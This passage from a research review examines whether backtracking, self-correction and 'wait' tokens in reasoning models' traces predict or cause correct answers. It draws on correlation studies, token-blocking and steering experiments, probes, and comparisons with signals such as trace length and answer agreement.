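To control for question difficulty, they subtracted each question's average score from the score of each of its traces, did the same for correctness, and correlated the differences. Suppose the 16 traces for a question average 30% review and 12 of them are right. A right trace with 20% review is then 10 percentage points below average on review and 0.25 above average on correctness. The analysis left out questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, because they offer no comparison between right and wrong traces.

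In most models, shorter traces and traces with less review were more often right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception on mathematics, where its right traces contained more review. The failed-step fraction was the most consistent measure. A lower fraction had a statistically significant correlation with right answers in all ten models, on both mathematics and science.

The correlations in mathematics were strongest on the three hardest of HARP's six levels. Results were mixed on easier problems, where some of the DeepSeek models did better with longer traces and more review. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model can solve an easy problem in many ways, so which way it chooses matters less.

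The researchers found no consistent link across models between accuracy and three plausible predictors: whether the model gave a specific reason for each review, where in the trace the review fell, and how many steps the first failed step was from the problem.

Temperature could account for some of the correlations. For every model except Claude, the 16 traces came from four temperature settings between 0.3 and 1.0. If higher temperatures produce both more failed steps and more wrong answers, the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

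### A small graph

The following invented trace looks for two whole numbers with a sum of 17 and a product of 60.

| Node | Builds on | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The problem | none | successful |
| 2. Try 10 and 7: the product is 70 | 1 | failed |
| 3. Try 9 and 8: the product is 72 | 1 | failed |
| 4. Write x(17 − x) = 60 | 1 | successful |
| 5. Rearrange to x² − 17x + 60 = 0 | 4 | successful |
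| 6. Factor into (x − 5)(x − 12) = 0 | 5 | successful |
| 7. Check that 5 + 12 = 17 and 5 × 12 = 60 | 6 | successful |
| 8. Answer: 5 and 12 | 6, 7 | successful |

Two of the eight nodes failed, so the failed-step fraction is 2/8, or 0.25. If the check in node 7 is the only review and takes up 60 of the trace's 400 characters, the review ratio is 0.15.

Without the check, the review ratio would fall to 0 but the failed-step fraction would rise to 2/7, or about 0.29. A successful check therefore makes a trace look worse on review ratio and better on failed-step fraction. If much of Claude's review in mathematics consisted of successful checks, this might explain why its right traces there had more review but fewer failed steps.

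The fraction also depends on how finely the judge divides the trace. If the judge drew the two guesses as a single node, the fraction for the same text would be 1/7, or about 0.14.

### Choosing one trace out of 64

A correlation can be statistically significant and still too weak to use. Feng and colleagues therefore had each model write 64 traces per question on AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, and used each measure to pick one. Picking the trace with the lowest failed-step fraction raised accuracy on AIME by roughly 5–13% over a random pick, and it also produced significant gains for every model on GPQA-Diamond. Picking the shortest trace or the one with the least review helped most models, but less. (For Claude, the researchers picked the trace with the most review.)

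Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew the graphs without seeing the correct answers. It was the weakest of the models at the AIME problems, so it probably wasn't solving them and marking the traces against its own solutions. Whether it classified an answer as right or wrong could still have affected how it coloured the steps. Feng and colleagues note that it sometimes marked every step successful even when it labelled the final answer wrong, which suggests that any effect was limited.

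In the same test on HARP, accuracy fell to 0 when the researchers picked the Qwen trace with the least text or the least review. They suspect that Qwen had trained on these problems, but a model that remembers an answer should be able to give it correctly in a short trace. A score of exactly zero looks more like a technical fault, such as empty or broken outputs being picked because they were the shortest.

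The selection test shows that the failed-step fraction is a useful predictor. Feng and colleagues also describe the test as causal evidence, which it isn't, because picking among finished traces doesn't change them. Their other experiment, in which they deleted failed branches, bears more directly on cause. Measuring the fraction requires a capable model to read every trace, but a small model may be enough in future, since *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B to judge failed steps from a similar prompt.

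### Bursts of backtracking

Rezazadeh and Davoodi studied how backtracking is spread through 6,000 AIME traces written by Qwen3-8B. The same model gave each line a score from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the line backtracks. The researchers treat this score as a measure of severity, although a minor correction can also score high if it is clearly a correction.

Two successive events, or lines that reach the chosen threshold, belong to the same burst if they start no more than 500 words apart. Suppose a trace has events at these word positions:

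400, 2,100, 2,450, 2,900, 4,000, 4,600, 4,950

The gaps between events are 1,700, 350, 450, 1,100, 600 and 350 words. Every gap over 500 words starts a new burst, so the trace has four bursts: one event at 400, three from 2,100 to 2,900, one at 4,000, and two from 4,600 to 4,950. Rezazadeh and Davoodi mostly count bursts with at least two events, which they call multi-bursts. This trace has two multi-bursts, which contain five of its seven events.

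The table compares right and wrong traces. Where it gives a range of thresholds, the figures cover every threshold the researchers tried in that range.

| Measure | Right, AIME 2024 | Wrong, AIME 2024 | Right, AIME 2025 | Wrong, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 5,752 | 14,898 | 6,385 | 14,627 |
| Median position of first event, thresholds 20–40 | about 2,000 | about 3,000 | about 1,700 | about 2,500 |
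| Median position of first event, thresholds 50–60 | about 2,500 | about 3,500 | about 2,100 | about 3,500 |
| Average multi-bursts, threshold 20 | 1.90 | 4.78 | 2.26 | 4.52 |
| Average multi-bursts, threshold 50 | 1.21 | 3.99 | 1.42 | 3.36 |
| Share of lines in the last 5% of the trace that are events, thresholds 20–40 | 4–5% | 21–25% | about 3% | 13–15% |

Rezazadeh and Davoodi conclude that an early, isolated repair is compatible with a right answer, while repeated backtracking late in a trace suggests a wrong one. They also note that one severe line is weak evidence by itself. On AIME 2024, about 55% of lines scoring 60–70 came from wrong traces. They compare this with a baseline of 26.8%, the share of traces that were wrong. But wrong traces are much longer and contain close to half of all the text, so a severe line is only slightly more likely than any other line to come from one.

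### How much of the pattern is length

The timing of the first event is weaker evidence than it seems. Right traces are usually short, so any first event has to come early. As a share of trace length, the first event comes later in right traces than in wrong ones. On AIME 2024, 2,000 words is about 35% of the way through the median right trace, while 3,000 words is only about 20% of the way through the median wrong one. This may be why Feng and colleagues, who compared traces on the same question, found almost no link between accuracy and the depth of the first failed step.

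Length could also explain most of the difference in bursts. The median wrong trace on AIME 2024 is 2.6 times as long as the median right one, and wrong traces have 2.5 times as many multi-bursts at a threshold of 20. At a threshold of 50 they have 3.3 times as many, so severe backtracking may cluster more than length alone would predict. On AIME 2025, the burst counts rise roughly in line with length at both thresholds.

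The evidence on late revision is harder to dismiss because it compares traces at the same relative point. Near the end, a line in a wrong trace was four to five times as likely to be a revision event as a line in a right one. Part of the reason may be that a model that has settled on an answer uses its last lines to write it up, while one that runs out of tokens stops in the middle of its search and counts as wrong. Late backtracking would then show that the model never settled on an answer, which is useful to know but which a user could often see directly.

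The researchers repeated the comparison with two other models, Phi-4-reasoning and Qwen3.5-9B, and two other question sets, GPQA-Diamond and OmniMath. Wrong traces were longer and had more multi-bursts in all 12 combinations of model and question set. The gap was smallest on GPQA-Diamond, where Qwen3-8B averaged 0.77 multi-bursts in right traces and 1.05 in wrong ones. The direction stayed the same when the 500-word limit was changed to 250 or 1,000, so the result held in all 72 comparisons, although these reuse the same 12 sets of traces. At a threshold of 20, however, the burst count grew less than the median length from right to wrong traces in 11 of the 12 combinations. The averages pool questions, so they don't show how well bursts separate right from wrong traces on a single question.

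The late-revision pattern may not extend to other kinds of reasoning. *AbductionBench* (2026) tested eight models on tasks such as diagnosis, where the model has to find the best explanation for a set of facts. Backtracking and expressions of uncertainty were most common near the middle of the trace, where they were more common in wrong traces than in right ones. Unresolved contradictions were already more common in wrong traces in the first steps. The researchers compared traces within each dataset but not within each question, and they did not systematically measure their judge's accuracy.

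### Stopping a trace early

Rezazadeh and Davoodi also tested whether they could use bursts to identify failing traces before they finish. At a fixed point in each trace, their rule predicts whether the trace will fail and drops it if so. The prediction is based on the events so far, including how often they occur, how tightly they cluster and when the first severe one came. They trained the rule on other problems and compared it with a simple length limit, which keeps only traces that finish by that point.

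The table shows the accuracy of the kept traces, and its last column shows the share of traces that the burst rule dropped. Without filtering, accuracy was 73.2% on AIME 2024 and 64.5% on AIME 2025.

| Test set | Words written | Plain limit | Rule using only the rate of events | Burst rule | Dropped by the burst rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 2,000 | 10.0% | 73.4% | 73.5% | 21.7% |
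| AIME 2024 | 5,000 | 45.7% | 71.4% | 68.2% | 64.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 8,000 | 71.9% | 76.0% | 73.9% | 42.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 12,000 | 80.6% | 79.1% | 79.4% | 26.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 2,000 | 6.7% | 64.5% | 64.5% | 27.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 5,000 | 35.9% | 61.6% | 60.2% | 49.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 8,000 | 54.4% | 64.4% | 64.1% | 45.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 12,000 | 71.7% | 69.4% | 69.3% | 35.0% |

The burst rule's very large lead at 2,000 words is probably an artefact of scoring. At that limit, the plain rule kept only about 0.2% of the traces, or roughly a dozen. Its accuracies of 10.0% and 6.7% match three and two problems out of 30, which is what we would expect if all the traces it kept were right and every problem with no remaining traces scored zero.

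At 2,000 words, the burst rule dropped more than a fifth of the traces but did barely better than no filter. At 5,000 words it did worse than no filter, perhaps partly because of the same scoring. It clearly helped only at 12,000 words, where the plain limit did slightly better. At 5,000 and 8,000 words, using only the rate of events worked better than the full rule.

Simple rules also did well on finished traces. A filter based only on clustering reached 77.8% and 68.0%, while one that only counted events reached 79.2% and 69.4%. The plain 12,000-word limit beat both and discarded fewer traces. If accuracy is an average over problems, as the scores suggest, the limit must have gained by keeping better traces for the same problems, not by discarding hard problems. This agrees with what Feng and colleagues found about length.

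Clustering carries some extra information. In statistical tests at fixed depths, adding burst features to simpler measures of how much a trace had backtracked improved predictions, most clearly at 5,000 words. But the filtering results suggest the improvement is too small to matter much in practice.

### Whether the model had reason to change course

*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated cases where a model leaves a dead end from cases where it gives up a good idea, which neither a failed-step fraction nor a burst count does. The study used logic puzzles, arithmetic puzzles and planning tasks. A language model turned each step of a Qwen3-8B trace into a formal operation, and a program tracked what had been established so far. Whenever Qwen3-8B abandoned a line of work, the program checked whether a correct solution was still reachable from there.

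When steps were flagged as premature switches because of words such as "alternatively", half of them had abandoned a line of reasoning that could no longer succeed. Counting such words therefore mixes sensible switches with mistaken ones.

The next table shows how features of a trace relate to wrong answers, comparing traces of the same length on the same task. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and 2 means the odds of a wrong answer are twice as high.

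| What happens in the trace | Odds ratio for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| It abandons a line that could still succeed | 1.07 |
| It rejects such a line for a false reason | 0.87 |
| It keeps searching or rechecking while it holds a correct solution | 0.08 |
| It derives a result that its earlier results don't permit | 2.90 |
| It commits to an answer that contradicts its results or the task | 10.12 |

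Abandoning a workable idea hardly changed the odds of a wrong answer. It mainly delayed the model, which typically spent about a fifth of its tokens on other ideas before returning. At least for these puzzles, this counts against the proposal by Wang and colleagues that models fail because they drop promising approaches too soon. Invalid steps that the model failed to catch were a much stronger sign of a wrong answer.

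The two most extreme ratios are close to true by definition, because a trace that already holds a correct solution will usually give it as the answer, and an answer that contradicts the task is wrong. The label for premature switches is also unreliable, since expert annotators agreed with only 32% of the steps the program flagged as underthinking, compared with 27% for switch words. Length and task alone separated right from wrong traces with an AUROC of 0.86, which left limited room for other signals to improve the prediction.

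### Amount and presence

Feng and colleagues found that traces with more review were usually less accurate, but Nyandwi and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's traces with a self-correction were about 27 points more accurate than those without one. Both studies compared traces on the same question, so the usual reason given, that hard questions cause both revision and error, can't explain the conflict.

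Their findings may differ because they measured different things. The review ratio measures the amount of review, including rechecks that confirm earlier work. The self-correction label records only whether a trace explicitly revises an earlier claim at least once, so a trace with one revision gets the same label as a trace with thirty. Both findings can be true of the same traces, as in this invented set of 12 for one question.

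| Traces | Self-corrections in each | Review ratio | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | 10% | 2 |
| 6 | one | 20% | 6 |
| 2 | many | 70% | 0 |

Six of the eight traces with a self-correction are right (75%), compared with two of the four without one (50%), a difference of 25 percentage points. But review makes up an average of 40% of the wrong traces and 17.5% of the right ones, so although a single repair is a good sign in this sample, constant revision is a bad one.

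Real traces may not follow this pattern. It fits two findings by Nyandwi and colleagues. Self-correction typically appears about a third of the way through a trace, well before the answer, and among traces with a detected error, those that corrected themselves did much better. But the pattern doesn't fit the AIME traces of Rezazadeh and Davoodi, where the few traces with no backtracking were nearly all correct, though perhaps only because their problems were easy.

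A difference between the judges could also explain part of the conflict. GPT-4o was given the correct answers when it labelled self-correction, but Feng and colleagues' judges were not.

The effect of revision may also depend on a question's difficulty, even when comparing traces for the same question. Qwen3-4B got about 88% of its MATH-500 traces right, so most of these questions were easy for it. Feng and colleagues found that review was most clearly linked to lower accuracy on hard mathematics, with mixed results on easy problems. A model can often fix a mistake on a problem within its ability, but on a harder one it may only replace one wrong idea with another.

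Frequent self-correction isn't always a sign of a wrong answer. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) measured how densely self-corrections occurred in traces on two sets of reasoning problems, controlling for the model, the problem and the trace's length. Density had no statistically significant link with correctness on either set (p = 0.15 and 0.16). Hedging was denser in wrong traces on one set, but not detectably so on the other. Some of the link that other studies found between frequent revision and wrong answers may therefore be due to trace length.

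A direct test would collect several traces per question, on easy and hard questions, and have a judge that can't see the answers count the self-corrections in each trace. Comparing traces with no corrections, one correction and many would show whether accuracy rises with the first correction and falls with later ones.

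## Whether revision causes right answers or only accompanies them

Even if traces with one correction are more accurate than traces with none, the correction may not be the reason. A model that is good at a type of problem may be more likely both to catch its mistakes and to reach the right answer. Frequent revision may also occur when a model can't solve the problem, and it may fail anyway. To test whether revision itself affects accuracy, researchers have to add, remove or alter it and check whether the answers change.

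### What changing a trace can show

In the earlier example of 100 traces, 54 of the 60 smooth traces end in a right answer, and revision raises the number of right answers among the other 40 from 8 to 20, for a total of 74. If a researcher blocks all revision, the total falls to 62. If the researcher forces the model to revise the 60 smooth traces too, it might correct one of the six wrong answers and spoil three of the 54 right ones, for a total of 72.

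So revision can help when a model does it spontaneously and harm when someone imposes it. The lift, −40 points in this example, does not measure either effect.

Real experiments don't isolate the effect of revision. A model that can't write "wait" can still check its work in other words. Adding "wait" makes the trace longer as well as making it express more doubt, and asking a question again gives the model another attempt. Deleting an abandoned line of reasoning removes both the mistake and the backtracking.

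### Blocking the words

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, tested NoWait, a method that almost stops a model from writing reflection tokens by giving listed words a very low score whenever the model picks its next token. They chose the words from those QwQ-32B used often on AIME 2025. The list includes "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and "check", but also "now", "any" and "other".

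The paper's headline result is that traces became 27–51% shorter without making the models less useful. In the text-only models, the cuts were smaller.

| Model | Test set | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with NoWait | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | AMC 2023 | 91.3% | 95.5% | −30% |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 71.3% | −16% |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 68.0% | −31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AMC 2023 | 90.0% | 96.0% | −29% |
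| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 69.3% | −26% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AIME 2025 | 59.3% | 62.7% | −23% |
| Qwen3-32B | AMC 2023 | 97.5% | 96.7% | −13% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2024 | 81.3% | 83.3% | −16% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 64.4% | −14% |

Accuracy rose in five of these comparisons and fell in four. Most of the differences are small. On AIME, a two-point change over five runs amounts to three answers out of 150.

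Traces shrank the most for Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, a model that also takes images. They were 40–60% shorter on four image tests, and the model lost accuracy on all four, including 7.25 points on the hardest. A second image model, QvQ-72B-Preview, lost 0.1 to 4 points on the same tests.

Smaller Qwen3 models, which learned to reason by distillation, depended more on the blocked words. Their accuracy held up about as well as Qwen3-32B's on AMC 2023, but it fell by more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 points on AIME 2025. Wang, Feng and colleagues suggest that these models learned a fixed reasoning structure from examples, and that removing the words breaks it.

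Later tests also gave mixed results. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) penalised eight such words and found that accuracy on MATH-500 stayed about the same at every difficulty level, while responses were roughly 1,000 tokens shorter. But in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) blocked nine words in two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, and accuracy fell by around 10%. *Inherited, Not Invented* describes a more selective test in four models, which blocked "wait" only after steps where the model was fairly certain of its next words. The test did not meet its preregistered criteria for success.

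Where accuracy held up, the experiments show that a model doesn't need the blocked words, but it may still need revision. In one NoWait example, Qwen3-32B went through much the same algebra five times with no words blocked. With the words blocked, it still rejected an invalid root and checked its solution against both original equations. Kim, Luo and colleagues also saw blocked models express doubt in other ways.

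The 32,768-token limit could also hide some harm. Shorter traces are more likely to finish within the limit, and the correct answers gained that way could offset those lost because the model didn't check its work.

### Adding "wait"

Muennighoff and colleagues popularised the opposite intervention in *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (January 2025), which appends "wait" when a model is about to end its trace so that it continues. They reported better accuracy, but Feng and colleagues cite several later studies in which repeated "wait"s raised accuracy at first and then lowered it, or made it fluctuate.

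*The Markovian Thinker* (2025) tried a similar method on distilled R1 models, with up to 20 forced continuations. The traces grew longer, but accuracy was lower than with ordinary sampling in almost every case. According to the paper, these models already check and backtrack, so forcing them to continue makes them second-guess useful partial work.

A forced "wait" may help more when a model stops too soon. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) studied a 9-billion-parameter model that training on repeated solutions had made fragile, so that it lost much of its accuracy when trained further. The researchers appended "wait" to any response that ended before 1,024 tokens or had no final answer. This recovered 41% of the fragile model's extra accuracy loss after one kind of further training, but only 6.5% after another. The same cue lowered the accuracy of undamaged models by 1.1–2.5 points,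 and by 9.3 points in one case.

In the case where "wait" recovered only 6.5% of the loss, the fragile model's accuracy was 37.6% when the researchers continued only responses without a final answer, and 26.1% when they also continued short responses that already had one.

### Asking the model to reconsider

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro used a stronger intervention. After Qwen2.5-1.5B had answered each question, they queried it again with the same settings and added "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." The next table compares the two passes. The percentages in brackets follow from the published counts.

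| | Mathematics | Crosswords |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers | 320,000 | 83,200 |
| First-pass accuracy | 32.2% | 9.7% |
| Second-pass accuracy | 40.6% | 10.2% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 50,574 (23% of wrong answers) | 5,380 (7%) |
| Right answers spoiled | 23,500 (23% of right answers) | 5,004 (62%) |

On mathematics, the model was about as likely to spoil a right answer as to correct a wrong one. Accuracy rose because it had about twice as many wrong answers to correct. If p is first-pass accuracy, c the chance of correcting a wrong answer and s the chance of spoiling a right one, then:

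change in accuracy = (1 − p) × c − p × s

When a second pass corrects about 23% of wrong answers (c) and spoils about 23% of right ones (s), it helps only if the model is wrong at least about half the time. At those rates, a model with 90% accuracy would lose about 18 points. That loss is not a forecast, because a stronger model would probably spoil fewer right answers, but it shows why a gain in a weak model may not carry over to a strong one.

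*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found a similar pattern on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. On questions of medium difficulty, prompting a model to reflect helped when most or all of its candidate answers were wrong and often hurt when half or more were right. On hard questions, it hurt only when all were right. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also measured larger gains when the model's first answer had high entropy, and in mathematics such answers were more often wrong.

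Random flipping can't explain the rise on mathematics, since a second draw from the same distribution would leave average accuracy unchanged. But comparing one pass with two doesn't separate the effect of doubt from other effects of the second prompt, such as the instruction to think "step by step", which may have helped. A second pass with a neutral prompt would be a better baseline.

Kim, Luo and colleagues included a control of this kind. They took wrong traces from Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base and cut each one 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of the way through. The model then continued from the cut, either with nothing added or after a short phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" Adding the phrase led to a right answer for around 15% of the wrong traces. Continuing without it led to fewer right answers, and almost none when the cut came at 90%.

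This is good evidence that expressing doubt can cause a right answer, even when the phrase gives no hint of where the mistake is. However, every trace in the experiment was wrong, so the experiment couldn't test whether expressing doubt also turns right answers into wrong ones. It measures c in the formula above but not s, and someone who doesn't know which answers are wrong needs both.

Kim, Luo and colleagues also prove that occasional doubt is enough for a model to converge on the right answer, assuming that each expression of doubt while the model is still uncertain reduces its uncertainty about the right answer by at least a fixed amount. Convergence follows easily from that assumption, but whether doubt usually has this effect is the point in dispute.

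### Deleting failed attempts

Feng and colleagues tested whether an abandoned attempt still affects a model after it backtracks. They took 80 wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from GPT-oss-120B, all on HARP mathematics problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet marked where each failed branch began. The researchers cut each trace at the end of the first or last failed branch, then had the model continue eight times from each of three versions: with the branch left in, with it deleted, and with a short summary in its place.

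| Model | Branch | Left in | Deleted | Summarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B | first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-oss-120B | last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the failed branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. Replacing it with a summary worked nearly as well in three of the four cases, so the harm seems to come more from the full text of the failed attempt than from the information that it failed. Feng and colleagues conclude that current models don't fully "unsee" their mistakes.

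Selection may account for some of the gain. Every trace ended in a wrong answer, so any stretch of its text is more likely than usual to have contributed to the error. Going back to an earlier point gives the model a chance to avoid that error, even if the deleted part was not unusual. The researchers could check this by deleting stretches of equal length that are marked as successful in the graph.

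The result is also evidence about failed attempts, not backtracking. A model that has reached a dead end may do much better by backtracking, even if it would have done better still by avoiding the dead end. To measure the benefit of backtracking, the researchers would have to compare it with staying on the failed branch.

### Steering reflection from inside

Researchers can also change revision by altering the activations that lead to it. Steering a conversational feature doubled one small model's accuracy on Countdown, but effects elsewhere have been smaller. Zhu and colleagues compared a model's internal state just before "wait" with its state at the same kind of token, such as a full stop, when no reflection followed. They then steered the model using the average difference between the two states. Adding this difference raised accuracy by up to 12%, and subtracting it shortened outputs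 by over 32% without a significant loss of accuracy.

They also found that the two kinds of state form clearly separate groups, even in a base model that rarely reflects. This separation does not by itself establish real self-monitoring. A model computes its next word from its current state, so the states before "wait" would differ from the others even if the word were only a habit.

Two other results are consistent with a small effect. *Reflection Steering* (2026) reduced reflection on MATH-500, cutting reasoning tokens by 21.8% and lowering accuracy by 0.1 points. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) increased reflection in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, raising the average number of reflection tokens on AIME 2024 from 113.9 to 156.5. Accuracy rose from 16.67% to 20.00%, which the paper presents as confirmation that more reflection improves reasoning, but the gain is one extra right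 answer on 30 samples.

In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each of 32,768 features in an 8-billion-parameter distilled R1 model raised or lowered the probability of "wait" just before the word appeared. Strengthening some of the features made the model restart from an earlier point, express uncertainty or wrap up its answer, so these features affect the reasoning that follows as well as the choice of word.

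More of this behaviour didn't lead to better answers. The researchers strengthened four features, one at a time, over the first 100 tokens on 100 MATH-500 problems. Without steering, the model got 81 right. With three of the features, it got between 79 and 84 right and wrote 21–39% more. With the fourth, which makes "wait" more likely, it wrote 45% more and got only 61 right. This drop may be due to general disruption, since strengthening such features often made the model repeat "wait" over and over.

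### Following a model's leaning

A probe can show whether a written revision coincides with a change in the answer a model is heading towards. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B using four-option multiple-choice questions. Each probe learned to predict the model's final choice from the model's activations from the start of a trace up to a random point. On a new trace, the probe gives a probability for each option after every step, and a change in these probabilities indicates a change in how likely the model is to choose each option.

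R1's traces varied in whether the probe's prediction changed during the reasoning, as two examples show. In one, on the meaning of "New World Order", the probe gave over 90% to one option before the reasoning began. It stayed there while the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In the other, on the output of a line of Python 3, the probe's probability for the Python 2 answer first rose to about 90%. Then the model noted the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to a new answer.

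Traces like the first were common on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects. When the researchers stopped R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, R1 kept 97% of its accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, the answer became predictable more gradually, which suggests that the model needed the reasoning to reach it.

To see whether revisions go with uncertainty, Boppana and colleagues split R1's MMLU traces into two groups. In 215 of the 522 traces, the probe stayed at 90% or above throughout. These traces had 2.0 revisions (backtracking, reconsiderations and sudden realisations) per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the others.

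A twofold difference doesn't support the stronger claim in the paper's abstract that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. The difference may also partly reflect how hard the questions were, since the steadily confident traces probably come from easier ones.

The timing is even less clear. Boppana and colleagues looked for jumps of at least 20% in the leading option's probability and checked whether revisions occurred within ten steps of them. On MMLU, R1's reconsiderations were twice as common after a jump as elsewhere, so the change may have already happened by the time R1 wrote them. They found no such link on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS-120B, revisions tended to come before the jumps. The results also changed substantially when they varied the window and the jump size.

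Even a perfect match between revisions and jumps would not show whether revising improves accuracy. The probe predicts the answer the model will give, so a change from a right option to a wrong one also counts as a jump.

### Checks that change nothing

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, measured whether individual steps affect the answer. They made small random changes to the numbers in a step, had the model answer immediately afterwards, and recorded how much its confidence in its original final answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps also altered. The second test matters because a sound check may appear to have no effect when the steps before it are already correct.

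A step's True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two effects. Suppose altering a check lowers the model's confidence from 90% to 88% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 30% to 10% when they are altered too. The effects are 0.02 and 0.20, so the score is 0.11. Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its score is 0.005 or less.

By this measure, about 35% of steps in Kimi-K2.6's traces on MATH problems were decorative, as were nearly 60% in Qwen3.6-35B's. Most were intermediate calculations, but some were checks. In these cases, the model gave the wrong answer when the researchers altered the earlier steps but left a correct check in place. When they steered the model's activations to make it use the check, it recovered the right answer in up to about 51% of such cases. The check therefore contained usable information that the model had not used.

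The score is less suitable for judging backtracking. A sentence such as "let me try another approach" may contain no numbers to alter. It also mainly affects what the model writes next, which the score doesn't measure because the model is made to answer straight after the step. A change of approach could therefore score close to zero even if it determines the outcome.

### The chance of success from each point

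Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, used a measure that does include later effects. They cut a trace at some point, had the model finish it 128 times, and calculated the share of continuations that were right. This share, which they call the potential, estimates the chance of success from that point. If it rises from 30% before a paragraph to 60% after it, the paragraph has doubled the chance of a right answer.

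Among traces that ended correctly on AIME 2024, the potential rose steadily in only 15–45%, depending on the model. It fell sharply at some point in 18% of Qwen3-32B's correct traces and 41% of Qwen3-0.6B's, usually because the model followed an approach that looked promising but didn't work. Bachmann and colleagues say that such tangents are more common in reasoning models, but their figures don't consistently support this, since two Llama models without reasoning training had them in 33% and 40% of correct traces.

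These figures cover only traces that reach the right answer. Bachmann and colleagues prove that, among such traces, the average potential can never fall from one token to the next, because the traces were selected for their success. A rise in potential after "wait" in these traces would therefore not show that "wait" had helped.

Researchers could use the same measure to isolate the effect of spontaneous revision by applying it to all traces, at points where the model might or might not write "wait". Suppose the potential at one such point is 50%, and the model writes "wait" in 40% of its continuations. If 62% of the continuations with "wait" are right, then 42% of the others must be right, because 0.4 × 62 + 0.6 × 42 = 50. In this example, revising raises accuracy by 20 percentage points. Both sets of continuations share the same question and earlier text, so neither difficulty nor a previous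 mistake can explain the difference.

### Spontaneous and imposed revision

When Qwen2.5-1.5B spontaneously changed course on mathematics problems, its answers were about 8 points less accurate than its other answers to the same question. But when d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro told it to reconsider, its second attempts were about 8 points more accurate than its first. A user of this model could reasonably treat a spontaneous change of course as a sign that the answer may be wrong and still benefit from asking it to try again.

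Imposed revision also changes more answers. The second pass replaced 23% of the model's right answers with wrong ones, whereas most spontaneous rechecks only confirm the existing answer. A spontaneous recheck is therefore less likely to introduce an error or to correct one. The comparison is rough because the evidence on confirmatory rechecks comes from larger models.

Spontaneous self-correction may produce more right answers even if it is usually unwarranted. Kim, Luo and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge corrections that four reasoning models attempted when no error was visible. On average, only 24.4% of these corrections came when the reasoning had actually gone wrong. Suppose a model attempts 100 such corrections, 24 on wrong work and 76 on right work. If it repairs half of the wrong cases and spoils 5% of the right ones, it gains 12 right answers and loses about four.

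Those repair and spoiling rates are invented, and the real rates probably differ between models. The blocking experiments suggest that reflective wording matters more for distilled models than for large models trained by reinforcement learning. In the large models, useful and harmful revisions may cancel out, or the models may make the useful ones without the blocked words.

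## How well trace features predict correctness against other signals

Revision can help a user decide whether to trust an answer if it predicts correctness better than something easier to measure, even if it doesn't cause the answer to be right or wrong. The main alternatives are trace length, the confidence a model states when asked, agreement between several answers to the same question, token probabilities, and probes.

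Two studies each measure several of these signals on the same models. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) tests six reasoning models built on Qwen2.5, along with ordinary Qwen2.5 models, on ten sets of 1,000 questions. Eight of the sets are multiple choice, mostly on medicine, science and general knowledge, and two are trivia with free-form answers. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tests eight models on 1,171 problems, with eight attempts per model at each problem. The problems come from three mathematics sets with free-form answers (MATH-500, AIME and AMC) and two multiple-choice sets (GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro).

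### The signals side by side

In the table, the Qwen3 figures come from Althoubi and the OpenThinker2 figures from Devic and colleagues. The probe figures are Yan and colleagues' results for school-level arithmetic. The row on the shape of uncertainty comes from *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026), which describes how a model's token-by-token uncertainty rises and falls over a trace. High-entropy tokens are words such as "maybe", "wait" and "alternatively", which models tend to write where many different next words are likely.

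| Signal | What a user needs | Model | Test set | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among answers | eight runs | Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 0.92 |
| Trace length | the trace or its token count | Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 0.87 |
| Count of hedging words | the trace | Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 0.81 |
| Entropy of the answer's tokens | token probabilities | Qwen3, 8B and 32B | MATH-500 | 0.59–0.62 |
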